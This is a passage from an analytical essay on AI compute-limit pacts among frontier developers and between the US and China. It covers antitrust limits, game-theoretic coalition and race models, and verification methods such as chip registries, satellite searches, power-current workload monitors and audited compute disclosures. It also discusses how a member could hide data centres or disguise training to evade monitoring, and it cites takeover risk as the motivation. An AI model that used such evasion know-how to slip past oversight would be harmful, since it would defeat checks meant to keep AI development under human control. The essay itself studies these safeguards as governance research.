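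Developers under a compute limit would still compete to sell the models they have, so it isn't quite a limit on output. A court might therefore weigh its effects instead of condemning it automatically. But the developers couldn't count on a safety defence. In 1978, an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because the legal test is whether a restriction harms competition, not whether competition is good for the public.

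The article in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty already discourages developers from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It asks policymakers for clearer legal protection. Amodei similarly writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress passed a similar protection for joint research ventures in 1984, requiring courts to weigh their benefits instead of treating them as automatically illegal. A similar law for AI could protect agreements that a government agency had approved.

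Companies can do much safety work without an exemption. A company can delay its own model, publish its loss figures or admit evaluators without any agreement with its rivals. Companies may also lobby jointly for a law imposing restrictions that they couldn't lawfully agree on in private, and obeying that law wouldn't make them a cartel. But informal approval from officials doesn't make a private agreement lawful, so the developers couldn't safely add a compute limit to the White House accord just because the White House had asked for it.

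This may be one reason the proposals rely so much on companies acting alone. In Kaplan's description of Pachocki's plan, each company would adopt the common limits individually. That is safer than signing a contract, although a prosecutor could still argue that matching announcements amounted to an agreement. Adopting the limits individually also makes the promises easier to withdraw.

### Rules that a few firms would write

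Even if a pact among the leading companies were legal, other companies would have reason to distrust it. The signatories could choose rules that keep newcomers out, such as requiring expensive audits that a company with billions in revenue could easily afford. The Rupture Brief makes a related complaint about the perplexity limits, which the companies are drafting themselves and would measure on their own code.

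How much a compute limit would protect the leading companies depends on its form. Suppose OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the largest and smallest of the five, could each use 20% of the chips they had at the end of 2025 for capability research. OpenAI would have 348,000 H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI 124,000, so OpenAI would keep its lead of almost three to one. If each could instead use at most 124,000, they would be level, and smaller developers would have room to grow. The leaders will presumably prefer a percentage limit, which is a good reason not to let them choose the form alone.

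A legislature could give outsiders a say, though the big companies would lobby it too. Amodei's proposal is less self-serving on this point than critics might expect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules.

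### The United States and China

No U.S. law can bind Z.ai or DeepSeek, so the two governments would eventually have to deal with each other. So far they have made only a small start. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes in his November essay. A hotline might keep an accident from becoming a crisis, and it gives officials a reason to talk regularly. But it doesn't limit anything, so either government could keep training larger models.

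In the basic model, the two governments would sign a treaty at once. They have got no further than a hotline, which suggests that the model leaves out something important to them. Players in the model want their rivals to make less progress, but they gain nothing from being ahead. Amodei wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, which are meant to hold China back.

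## How racing changes the prediction

An analysis of climate agreements can leave out any gain from being ahead with little harm. If Germany cuts its emissions, Brazilian steelmakers may win some customers from German ones, but no country burns coal just to burn more of it than its rivals.

A developer outside a compute pact can free-ride, like a country outside a climate treaty, but it can also race. While the signatories limit their compute, it can take their customers, and a government outside the pact could gain a military advantage over those inside.

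Both motives give an outsider reason to stay out, but they affect signatories differently. Emissions cuts cost a country about the same whatever other countries do. A developer that slows down loses a great deal if its rivals carry on, but much less if they slow down too, because it then keeps its position relative to them. Racing therefore makes members of a partial pact worse off, but not members of a full one. It isn't obvious whether this makes the stable agreement smaller or larger.

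### How dangerous an unrestrained race is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race between n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution builds the first AI, which works safely with a probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins safely. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

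If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses s = μ/(n × enmity), or full precaution if that exceeds 1. At this level, the better chance of winning that a team would get by dropping a little precaution is balanced by the greater risk it would run if it won. The next table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, which makes the spread in capability twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

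| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous here. If the five teams know one another's capabilities, halving their enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%. Surprisingly, this knowledge increases the danger, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

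That finding assumes that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. If a small lead is nearly sure to win, the race is more dangerous when two states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, but otherwise that knowledge makes the race safer. A state that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks. In 1957, by contrast, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When the United States learned in 1961 that this belief was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

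Frontier developers are close together, so on this account, publishing exactly how close they are could make them more reckless if they are racing without an agreement. Parties to an agreement, however, need to know what the others are doing so they can respond.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds timing to the race by letting a state deploy a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, waits unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader gambles on deploying early, and the shared risk would fall if it drew level. A compute pact that froze the present order might leave a laggard in that position. Chinese developers trail by a few months and have far fewer chips, so they are capable enough to be tempted to gamble and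 may not expect to win otherwise.

These models help to show how much a pact would be worth, but the players in them can't make one.

### When pausing and racing are both stable

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The model's prediction then depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good it is to win.

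Suppose that the two states are level, that the loser gets nothing, and that a small lead counts for a lot. According to the paper's formulas, both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times. In between, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so both outcomes are stable and the result depends on what the states expect of each other. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9, so a pause is easier to reach when a lead is worth less.

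Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two companies that care only about profit. Each company chooses how fast to advance at every moment, while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The outcome depends on three quantities: the rate u at which a company's own progress raises its profit, the smaller rate v at which its rival's progress lowers it, and the speed g of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. The results below assume that the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research.

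- Below (1 − g)(u − v), the two companies can't keep to the pace of safety research, because either would gain by racing.
- Between (1 − g)(u − v) and (1 − g)u, pacing and racing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)u, pacing is stable and an all-out race isn't.

With u = 2, v = 1 and g = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If v rises to 1.5, so that a rival's progress does more damage, the lower limit drops to 0.25. Fiercer competition therefore makes cooperation possible at lower levels of danger. Two racing companies mostly cancel each other's gains, so they give up less by not racing.

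Slowing down alone is still a mistake in the middle range. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up, and then races, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. The prospect that any departure will start a race supports pacing. Barrett's objection to the grim strategy applies here too, since after a departure both companies might prefer to forgive it and go back to pacing. Both of these models have only two players, so neither can show how many would sign.

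### The basic model with rivalry

To find out, we can add racing to the basic model. Let each player lose ρ for every unit by which its own restraint exceeds the others' average, and gain ρ for every unit by which it falls short:

payoff = Q − q²/2 − ρ × (q − average restraint of the others)

A player now gains a = 1 − ρ from each unit of its own restraint, before subtracting q²/2 for q units of restraint. It gains e = 1 + ρ/(n − 1) from each unit of another player's restraint, partly through greater safety and partly through a lead in the race. If all n players sign, they restrain themselves equally and the rivalry term cancels out. With five players, each restrains itself by five units and gets 12.5, as before, regardless of how strong the rivalry is.

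The stable size stays at three as long as ρ is at most 1, so that a isn't negative. A member that leaves an agreement of k members gains (k − 1)²e²/2 by restraining itself less and loses (k − 1)e² because the others do the same. Rivalry multiplies both by e², so it doesn't change which is larger.

Once ρ is above 1, a player on its own doesn't restrain itself at all. A signatory restrains itself by a + (k − 1)e if that is positive and by nothing otherwise. Let α = −a/e. This is the number of fellow members a signatory needs just to break even on its first bit of restraint. With α = 2, three members would do nothing, because each has only two partners, but four would do something. The stable size is now the largest whole number up to

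2 + √(1 + α²)

or n, if that is smaller. The next table gives the results for five players.

| Rivalry (ρ) | Stable size | Restraint by each member | Total restraint | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Payoff of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 3.125 | 25 | 0 |
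| 12 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 16 | 0 |
| 16 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | – | 0 |

Setting ρ = 6 gives a = −5, e = 2.5 and α = 2, so four sign. The outsider gets 25, of which 10 comes from the members' restraint and 15 from being ahead of them. Each member gets only 3.125, but if one left, the other three would stop restraining themselves and everybody would get nothing. Setting ρ = 16 gives α = 3. Four members would then not restrain themselves, so all five sign and none can leave without ending the pact.

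When racing is fierce, either every member of the coalition holds back or none does. If one member leaves, the others stop holding back because restraint no longer benefits them while the leaver is racing, not because they are carrying out a punishment they would rather call off.

Between these cases, total restraint falls from 11 to 3 as rivalry (ρ) rises from 0 to 4, even though the coalition still has three members. Restraint recovers when a fourth member becomes necessary, at a ρ of about 4.8, then declines again until a fifth becomes necessary, at about 13.1. So a fiercer race isn't generally good for cooperation. Moderate rivals may do worst, because they compete enough to make restraint painful but too little to make everyone join.

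Nobody has measured ρ. A value of 16 means that a developer minds being one unit more restrained than its rivals sixteen times as much as it values one more unit of restraint by anybody. That may not be extreme for a company, since most of the benefit of safer AI goes to the public, while the company bears the whole loss when customers leave.

With ρ = 16, it is also stable for nobody to sign. The first four signatures would achieve nothing, so a developer that expects even one rival to refuse has no reason to sign. A minimum participation clause that requires all five would help, because the limits would bind nobody until all five had signed. The clause would also be more credible than in the basic model, because four developers could no longer do better by writing a new treaty without the fifth. With ρ = 6, they could still do better that way, and the fifth developer would hold out for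 its 25.

### Who else is in the race

All this assumes that the five American developers are the only players. If the three leading Chinese developers are also in the race and ρ is still 16, the five would not restrain themselves even if all of them signed, because each would lose too much ground to the three outside. At least six of the eight would have to join before any of them restrained itself. An agreement of six is the stable one, and each member would restrain itself by only 1.4 units.

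With ρ = 6, four players would sign whether there were five players or eight, but total restraint would fall from 10 units with five players to 2.3 with eight. For an early pact, this drop matters more than the stable size. Leaving China out loses some of the possible gain in the basic model, but in a fierce race it could mean that the American pact achieves no restraint at all.

If the US and Chinese governments are the only players, rivalry makes a treaty easier to keep. Each still gets 2 if both sign, but the payoff from leaving falls from 1.5 in the basic model to zero when ρ is 1 or more. So rivalry alone can't explain why the two governments have got no further than a hotline. They may not be equally matched, or at least one of them may not believe in the danger or may expect to win.

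### A player that doubts the danger

In the model, everyone agrees about how much good restraint does, but AI researchers disagree about the risk. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, so about half or more put the chance lower.

Suppose one developer in the pact of five with ρ = 16 thinks there is no danger at all, but minds falling behind as much as the others do. If all five still signed and chose the restraint that was best for them jointly, each would restrain itself by four units. The four believers would get 12 each, but the sceptic would get −8, because it restrains itself and sees no benefit. It therefore refuses to sign, and without it the other four do nothing, so total restraint is zero instead of the 25 units that five believers would have achieved.

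The sceptic would sign without being fully convinced, as long as it thought restraint did at least four ninths as much good as the others think. The others could also pay it to sign. Two units from each of them would cover its loss of 8 and leave them with 10 each, so payments would solve this problem much more cheaply than the free riding in the basic model. But a sceptic that knew the pact depended on it could ask for nearly everything the others stood to gain.

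A pact can survive more disagreement when the race is less fierce. With ρ = 6, a single sceptic takes the outsider's place and the other four keep the pact, but two sceptics would end it.

Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for future work, but their formulas give a similar result. If one state thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, and an equally capable rival thinks it would be only as bad as winning would be good, the worried state always pauses and its rival always races. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that the worried state may also become less careful, because a state that minds disasters more takes greater risks against a less worried rival than against an equally worried one.

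Roussel and colleagues are fairly hopeful because they think governments increasingly see the risk as serious. They point to open letters from experts, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but weaker evidence that a pause would be stable, since the perceived value of winning may have risen too. And if a pause needs every player to join, the views of the least worried matter more than the average. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly argues that accurate estimates of the risk are not enough unless every actor expects to do better when all show restraint than when all accelerate.

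A pact holds because its members would start racing again if one left, but members who are frightened enough might not. In Gan's example, each country values control over the technology at 4 and everything else about survival at 1. When a rival breaks the agreement, racing again recovers control worth 1.2 on average and adds 0.8 in expense and danger, so the threat is credible. If a country valued the rest of survival at 4 instead, racing again would add 1.4 in expense and danger, more than it recovered. The country would go on waiting while its rival advanced, so the rival would have less to fear from leaving.

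### A player that expects to win

In the model with rivalry, an all-out race leaves everyone with nothing because nobody gets ahead. But a developer that expects to win may prefer racing to the pact. Suppose that, with ρ = 16, the winner of an open race gets a prize worth 50. If each of five developers has a 20% chance of winning, racing is worth 10 to each, so they keep to the pact, which gives each 12.5. A developer that puts its own chance above 25% would rather race. All five could believe their chances are that high, although some of them would have to be wrong.

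*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, a race in which the winner gets nearly everything and a disaster hits everyone. In this model, the size of the disaster has no effect on whether a player waits. Greater danger even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy early despite expecting to end up worse off by doing so. Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger rules out an all-out race, but second place is worth more in their model. The company behind still makes a profit and can catch up, so it has something to protect. A player that will get almost nothing if it loses has much less reason to be careful.

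How sure of winning would a government have to be? Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple test for two states. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. A state stays if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × its chance of winning < 1

They suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that a race might carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. A state would then leave only if it thought it had at least a 74% chance of winning. That threshold would fall to 56% if winning were worth 2, and to 37% if it were worth 3. Doubt about the danger makes less difference here, since halving the chance of catastrophe to 5% lowers the threshold only from 74% to 70%. Governments may therefore need to agree about the value of winning more than about the risk.

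The same test applies to joining, and it is harder to meet for whoever is ahead. Aarne and Petrie think even a leader with an 80% chance of winning could plausibly join, but under their test and suggested values, it wouldn't. It would join only if the chance of catastrophe were about 17% or more. They also treat losing the race as being as bad as catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic. A state that would much rather lose to a rival than be destroyed has less to fear from a race, so leaving could be more tempting than these figures imply.

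Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could improve the terms by offering the leader concessions. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the leader shares other technology with a laggard that gives up the dangerous kind. This pact is self-enforcing, but if the rewards of being first are high, it works only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow.

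A wide gap is also a problem in Roussel and colleagues' model. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states behave alike, the leader pauses and the laggard races whenever a catastrophe would be about 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The leader is far enough ahead to be cautious, while the laggard sees the leader's pause as its only chance to win. A pact would have to give the laggard something it valued more than that chance.

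Winning the race may also bring less than developers expect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that rivals could steal a leader's models or other secrets, and that cyberattacks, or the threat of them, could stop anyone from building a big advantage. It concedes that none of this is conclusive, since AI could also help developers protect themselves. A developer that accepted the argument would see less to gain from leaving a pact. But the companies with the best security, which are probably also the leaders, have the least reason to accept it.

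Even if rivals are equally matched and all fear the danger, they need to detect when one of them stops complying. In the pact of five with ρ = 16, a member that left openly would get nothing, but one that raced secretly would get 100 instead of 12.5 until the others found out.

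## What can be verified, and what weak verification does to a coalition

A compute pact is only as strong as its members' ability to verify one another's compliance. Climate treaties are an encouraging but limited precedent for this kind of verification.

### Why emissions are easier to check

Most carbon dioxide emissions come from burning fuel, and a tonne of a given grade of coal always releases about the same amount. A government can therefore estimate its country's emissions from records of fuel production, imports and sales, many of which it needs for taxes anyway. Satellites can check large sources such as power stations. Industrialized countries report each year's emissions to the UN about fifteen months after the year ends. The delay does little harm because the climate responds to emissions that build up over decades, so if one country exceeds its cap for a year before anybody notices,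 the others lose almost nothing by responding the following year.

Precise monitoring still costs money. The Clean Development Mechanism let countries with Kyoto caps pay for emission cuts in poorer ones. I4CE's *Review of the experience with monitoring uncertainty requirements* reports that the added cost of stricter monitoring could become a major barrier to these projects in some sectors.

The quantity of compute is also fairly easy to measure, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. But the same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and run experiments for the next model in the afternoon, and neither the building's appearance nor any fuel record shows which it is doing.

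Delay in detecting cheating also matters much more. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of one plan for an international slowdown, warns that detection that took several days could be too slow. By then, AI systems that design their own successors might have made most of the progress the agreement was meant to prevent. The cheating party might also have copied its models and methods somewhere safe, which would give it a head start even if the other parties destroyed its data centres. This warning applies to a stage when AI does most of the research. For a pact signed today, detection within a few months seems a more realistic limit, since the leading American companies are usually about that far apart.

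### Counting chips and finding data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 taxonomy divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that monitored chips aren't used to break the agreement. It shows how well the parties can still do each task as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies make them. Only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. A registry could record each chip's path from the factory to a monitored data centre, and seven of the eight proposals in the taxonomy include such a registry. If tracking failed, the parties could stop production altogether.

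A registry started now would still have to account for the chips already sold. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it has matched only 15% of the total to particular data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably find data centres by their cooling equipment if the sites draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Electricity records have a similar weakness, since smaller sites increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings. If the owner is actively hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

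They conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. But the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Sales records and whistleblowers can also reveal what satellites miss. If the parties successfully track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

Satellites' blind spot for small data centres matters more for some limits than for others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The smallest data centre that satellites find reliably is over 600 times the size of a 16-H100 group, so verification has to rely mainly on supply records, informants and short-notice inspections.

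A pact among the biggest developers could tolerate the blind spot more easily. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would add only 3% to the 348,000 that a 20% limit would have left OpenAI for capability research at the end of 2025, but a site of 100,000 would add 29%.

### Seeing what the chips do

Once the parties know where the chips are, they have to find out what those chips compute. Ansari rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or control chips, including the five below.

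| Method | What it can show | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Who used how many chip-hours | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Usable now, but more engineering needed to identify AI work |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Needs engineering but no new research |
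| Meters built into chips | How many FLOP a chip has performed | Needs research, with no working prototype |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to evade detection.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran a small test of this kind. A sensor clipped around a power cable recorded the current flowing to an AI chip, without access to the chip's data. Kimpson used these recordings to train a statistical model to recognize permitted work and flag everything else. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When it monitored the chip continuously,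 it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. However, the model can fail without warning if the recordings it was trained on are flawed.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than a quarter of a million false alarms a day. A working system would have to combine signals from many chips before alerting anyone.

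*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains why false alarms endanger a treaty. If the parties treat every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but if a cheater can dismiss a real alarm as a fault, the monitoring deters nobody. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends by establishing whether the cause was a malfunction or cheating.

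In Kimpson's test, inference (running existing models) was permitted and all training was prohibited, which would suit a complete pause on training better than a compute limit. Lui (2026) points out in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking whether training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder than checking that there is none. A complete pause may therefore be easier to verify than a cap on run size or research share, even though members would have to give up far more.

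A pause would be very expensive with today's verification tools, however. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, it would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could go back to serving customers.

Built-in meters are further off. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Even if development began at once, a treaty could not rely on such meters until the middle of 2032 at the earliest. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, gives a more hopeful estimate that governments could verify AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.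 The time is probably shorter because the report envisages adding special verification hardware to data centres, which would not require waiting for a new generation of AI chips.

Human inspectors need no new technology. The superintelligence agreement would initially give them continuous physical access to the chips, and seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy include on-site inspectors. If inspectors couldn't determine what some of the chips were doing, the parties could switch those chips off.

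### Audited compute disclosures

A pact among companies could begin with their own records. Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal calls these records Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Each entry in a company's log would show the user, chip type and hours used, and the company would then sort the jobs into categories. The next table gives the full breakdown for their example company before and after it slows down.

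| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts as capability work, so the total falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect the delay alone to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to adopt a more durable policy.

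Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 of the company's other research projects, which the company would randomly select, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute in this category really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance would be 45% for one disclosure and 91% over four fortnightly disclosures. These figures assume the auditor would recognize a mislabelled project, which may be difficult when the boundary of capability research is so unclear.

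Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in how companies count compute create loopholes in existing rules. Signatories would have to agree on how to count compute before the limit took effect, because afterwards each would know which method suited it best.

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might really be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows. That is still less than a third of the example company's 66%, so a pact could achieve a great deal even with that error.

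The penalty for a false report also matters. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under a California law, SB 53, and moving as soon as possible to documents that carry real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. A chief executive liable for the figures would have a strong reason to check them.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs such audits, even one that doesn't limit compute directly. To enforce a waiting period, for example, an auditor has to know that the new model isn't running on any chips the company uses for research. The auditor must check that the declared chips do what the company reports and that the company has no undeclared chips. Company records can't rule out undeclared chips, so the disclosures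 would work best alongside a chip registry.

Evaluators who work inside a company could strengthen an audit, because they can talk to researchers and notice when a project doesn't match its description. Anthropic has already committed to admitting such evaluators, and a pact could require them from its first day. But they would depend on the company for access, and they couldn't inspect a data centre they didn't know about. If a company suddenly restricted their access, that would at least warn the other signatories.

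### Inspection and secrets

The most obvious objection to verification is that inspectors may learn things that help a rival. Frontier developers guard their training methods closely, and governments may fear that inspectors will pass them to a foreign state. The superintelligence agreement acknowledges that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the openness now required for verification could worsen a race by transferring technology between rivals.

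A trusted third party could inspect everything and report only whether each side complied, as financial auditors do with company accounts. That should work for companies in one country, where an auditor who leaked secrets would face legal action. Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers could find an auditor they would all trust.

One proposal is to use hardware for verification instead. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that would monitor everything going in and out. Processors in many enclosures could combine their records to prove, for example, that a training run used less than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model. If anybody tampered with an enclosure, it would erase the secret key used to authenticate its reports. The design would be public so that every government could check it.

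Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data centre that both sides have verified and that can check confidential data without revealing it. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed similar methods at a workshop in May 2026, according to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

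In the meantime, the signatories could choose methods that reveal less. Kimpson's sensor measures electrical current without reading the chip's data, and an audited disclosure could publish percentages without naming most projects. The objection is therefore stronger against a US–China treaty that depends on foreign inspectors than against a pact among American companies.

### What monitoring costs a coalition

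Most models of climate agreements leave out the cost of detecting violations. Barrett argued that a treaty that deters countries from leaving can also enforce compliance at no extra cost. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) reply in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* that this holds only if countries can observe each other's behavior perfectly and at no cost. The other members can't abandon an agreement in response to a violation they don't know about.

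In their model, the members pay for an independent body that monitors them and fines cheats. A simplified version uses the earlier all-or-nothing example, in which each member's restraint costs it 2.5 and brings every player a benefit of 1, so three players sign. If each member also pays 1 for monitoring, its total cost is 3.5 and an agreement needs four members to be worthwhile.

Costly monitoring can therefore make a coalition larger, because members need more partners to offset the expense. Whether the players are better off as a group depends on how many there are. With five players, their joint gain falls from 7.5 to 6, even though a fourth player restrains itself. With eight, it rises from 16.5 to 18, because more outsiders benefit from that restraint.

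Monitoring can also prevent an agreement. If monitoring cost each member 3, at least six would have to sign, so five players couldn't form a coalition. McEvoy and Stranlund find that errors in monitoring strengthen both effects, so agreements are possible in fewer cases but have more members when they form.

The result didn't hold up well in a laboratory test with real people. *The problem of maintaining compliance within stable coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2011) found that groups provided less of the shared benefit when members had to pay for enforcement. They provided more when the agreement required everyone to join. This matches the experiments on minimum participation and suggests that a compute pact shouldn't count on the cost of inspections to attract members.

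In the pact of five with ρ = 16, rivalry is so strong that all five must join, so the coalition cannot grow. Each member gets 12.5 from the pact and nothing without it, so each could spend up to 12.5 on monitoring. A foundation or a government could also pay, though a government might then want a say in what the inspectors looked for.

### How much detection deters a cheat

How good would monitoring have to be in that pact? A member gets 12.5 by complying. If it secretly abandons all its restraint while the other four keep to five units each, it gets 100: 20 from the others' restraint and 80 from getting ahead of them. If they find out, they stop too and it gets nothing. Let p be the chance that they find out before the cheat gains anything. Cheating doesn't pay if

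(1 − p) × 100 ≤ 12.5

so the chance of detection has to be at least 87.5%. That is a demanding standard for monitoring as a whole, although the monitor in Kimpson's experiment did better on a single chip.

The required chance of detection falls if secret racing is worth less. It would be 75% if secret racing were worth 50 instead of 100, and 50% if it were worth 25. Secret racing is also worth less if a member can hide only part of what it does, as the next table shows.

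| Restraint secretly abandoned | Payoff if nobody finds out | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| All five units | 100 | 87.5% |
| Three units | 68 | 82% |
| Two units | 50.5 | 75% |
| One unit | 32 | 61% |
| Half a unit | 22.4 | 44% |

Counting chips therefore helps even if nobody can see what every chip does, because it limits how much a member could hide. Suppose OpenAI's five units of restraint correspond to cutting capability research from 66% to 20% of its compute at the end of 2025, a reduction of about 800,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would then equal about 0.6 units, and a detection chance of about 50% would deter it. A 9% chance would be enough for a site of 10,000. So the pact could survive quite poor detection of small sites, as long as its members were almost certain to notice large-scale cheating at big ones. The calculation assumes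 that a small site brings only a small advantage, which may not hold if algorithms improve enough.

A looser limit helps less than one might expect, because it reduces the value of complying as well as the value of cheating. If the pact required two units of restraint from each member instead of five, complying would be worth 8 (36% less than before) and secretly abandoning all restraint would be worth 40 (60% less). An undetected cheat would still get five times as much as a member that complies, so the required chance of detection would be 80%.

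A fine would be a stronger deterrent. If a cheat caught by the others also had to pay a fine of 75, six times the value of complying, a 50% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. The US government could collect such a fine from an American developer by law, but nobody could collect it from the US or Chinese government, so a treaty between them needs better monitoring than a domestic limit.

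False alarms make complying less valuable. If a mistaken accusation ended the pact in one period out of five, complying would be worth only 10 on average, and the required chance of detection would rise to 90%. Harstad finds that when climate monitoring is imperfect, countries can make a damaging round of punishment less likely by investing in green technology, which reduces their temptation to pollute. An AI developer might do something similar by moving researchers and chips to safety work or serving customers in ways that are slow to reverse.

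How quickly the other members detect cheating can matter as much as how certain they are to detect it. Suppose they always find out eventually, the pact would otherwise last two years, and payoffs build up evenly over that time. A member then gains by cheating unless the others find out within three months, because a payoff of 100 for an eighth of the period equals a payoff of 12.5 for all of it. Fortnightly disclosures would easily meet that deadline, but an annual inspection might not. Even three months could be too long if the cheat used the time to build a model that sped up its own research, since it might then stay ahead after the others resumed racing.

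## How long a pact can last while outsiders catch up

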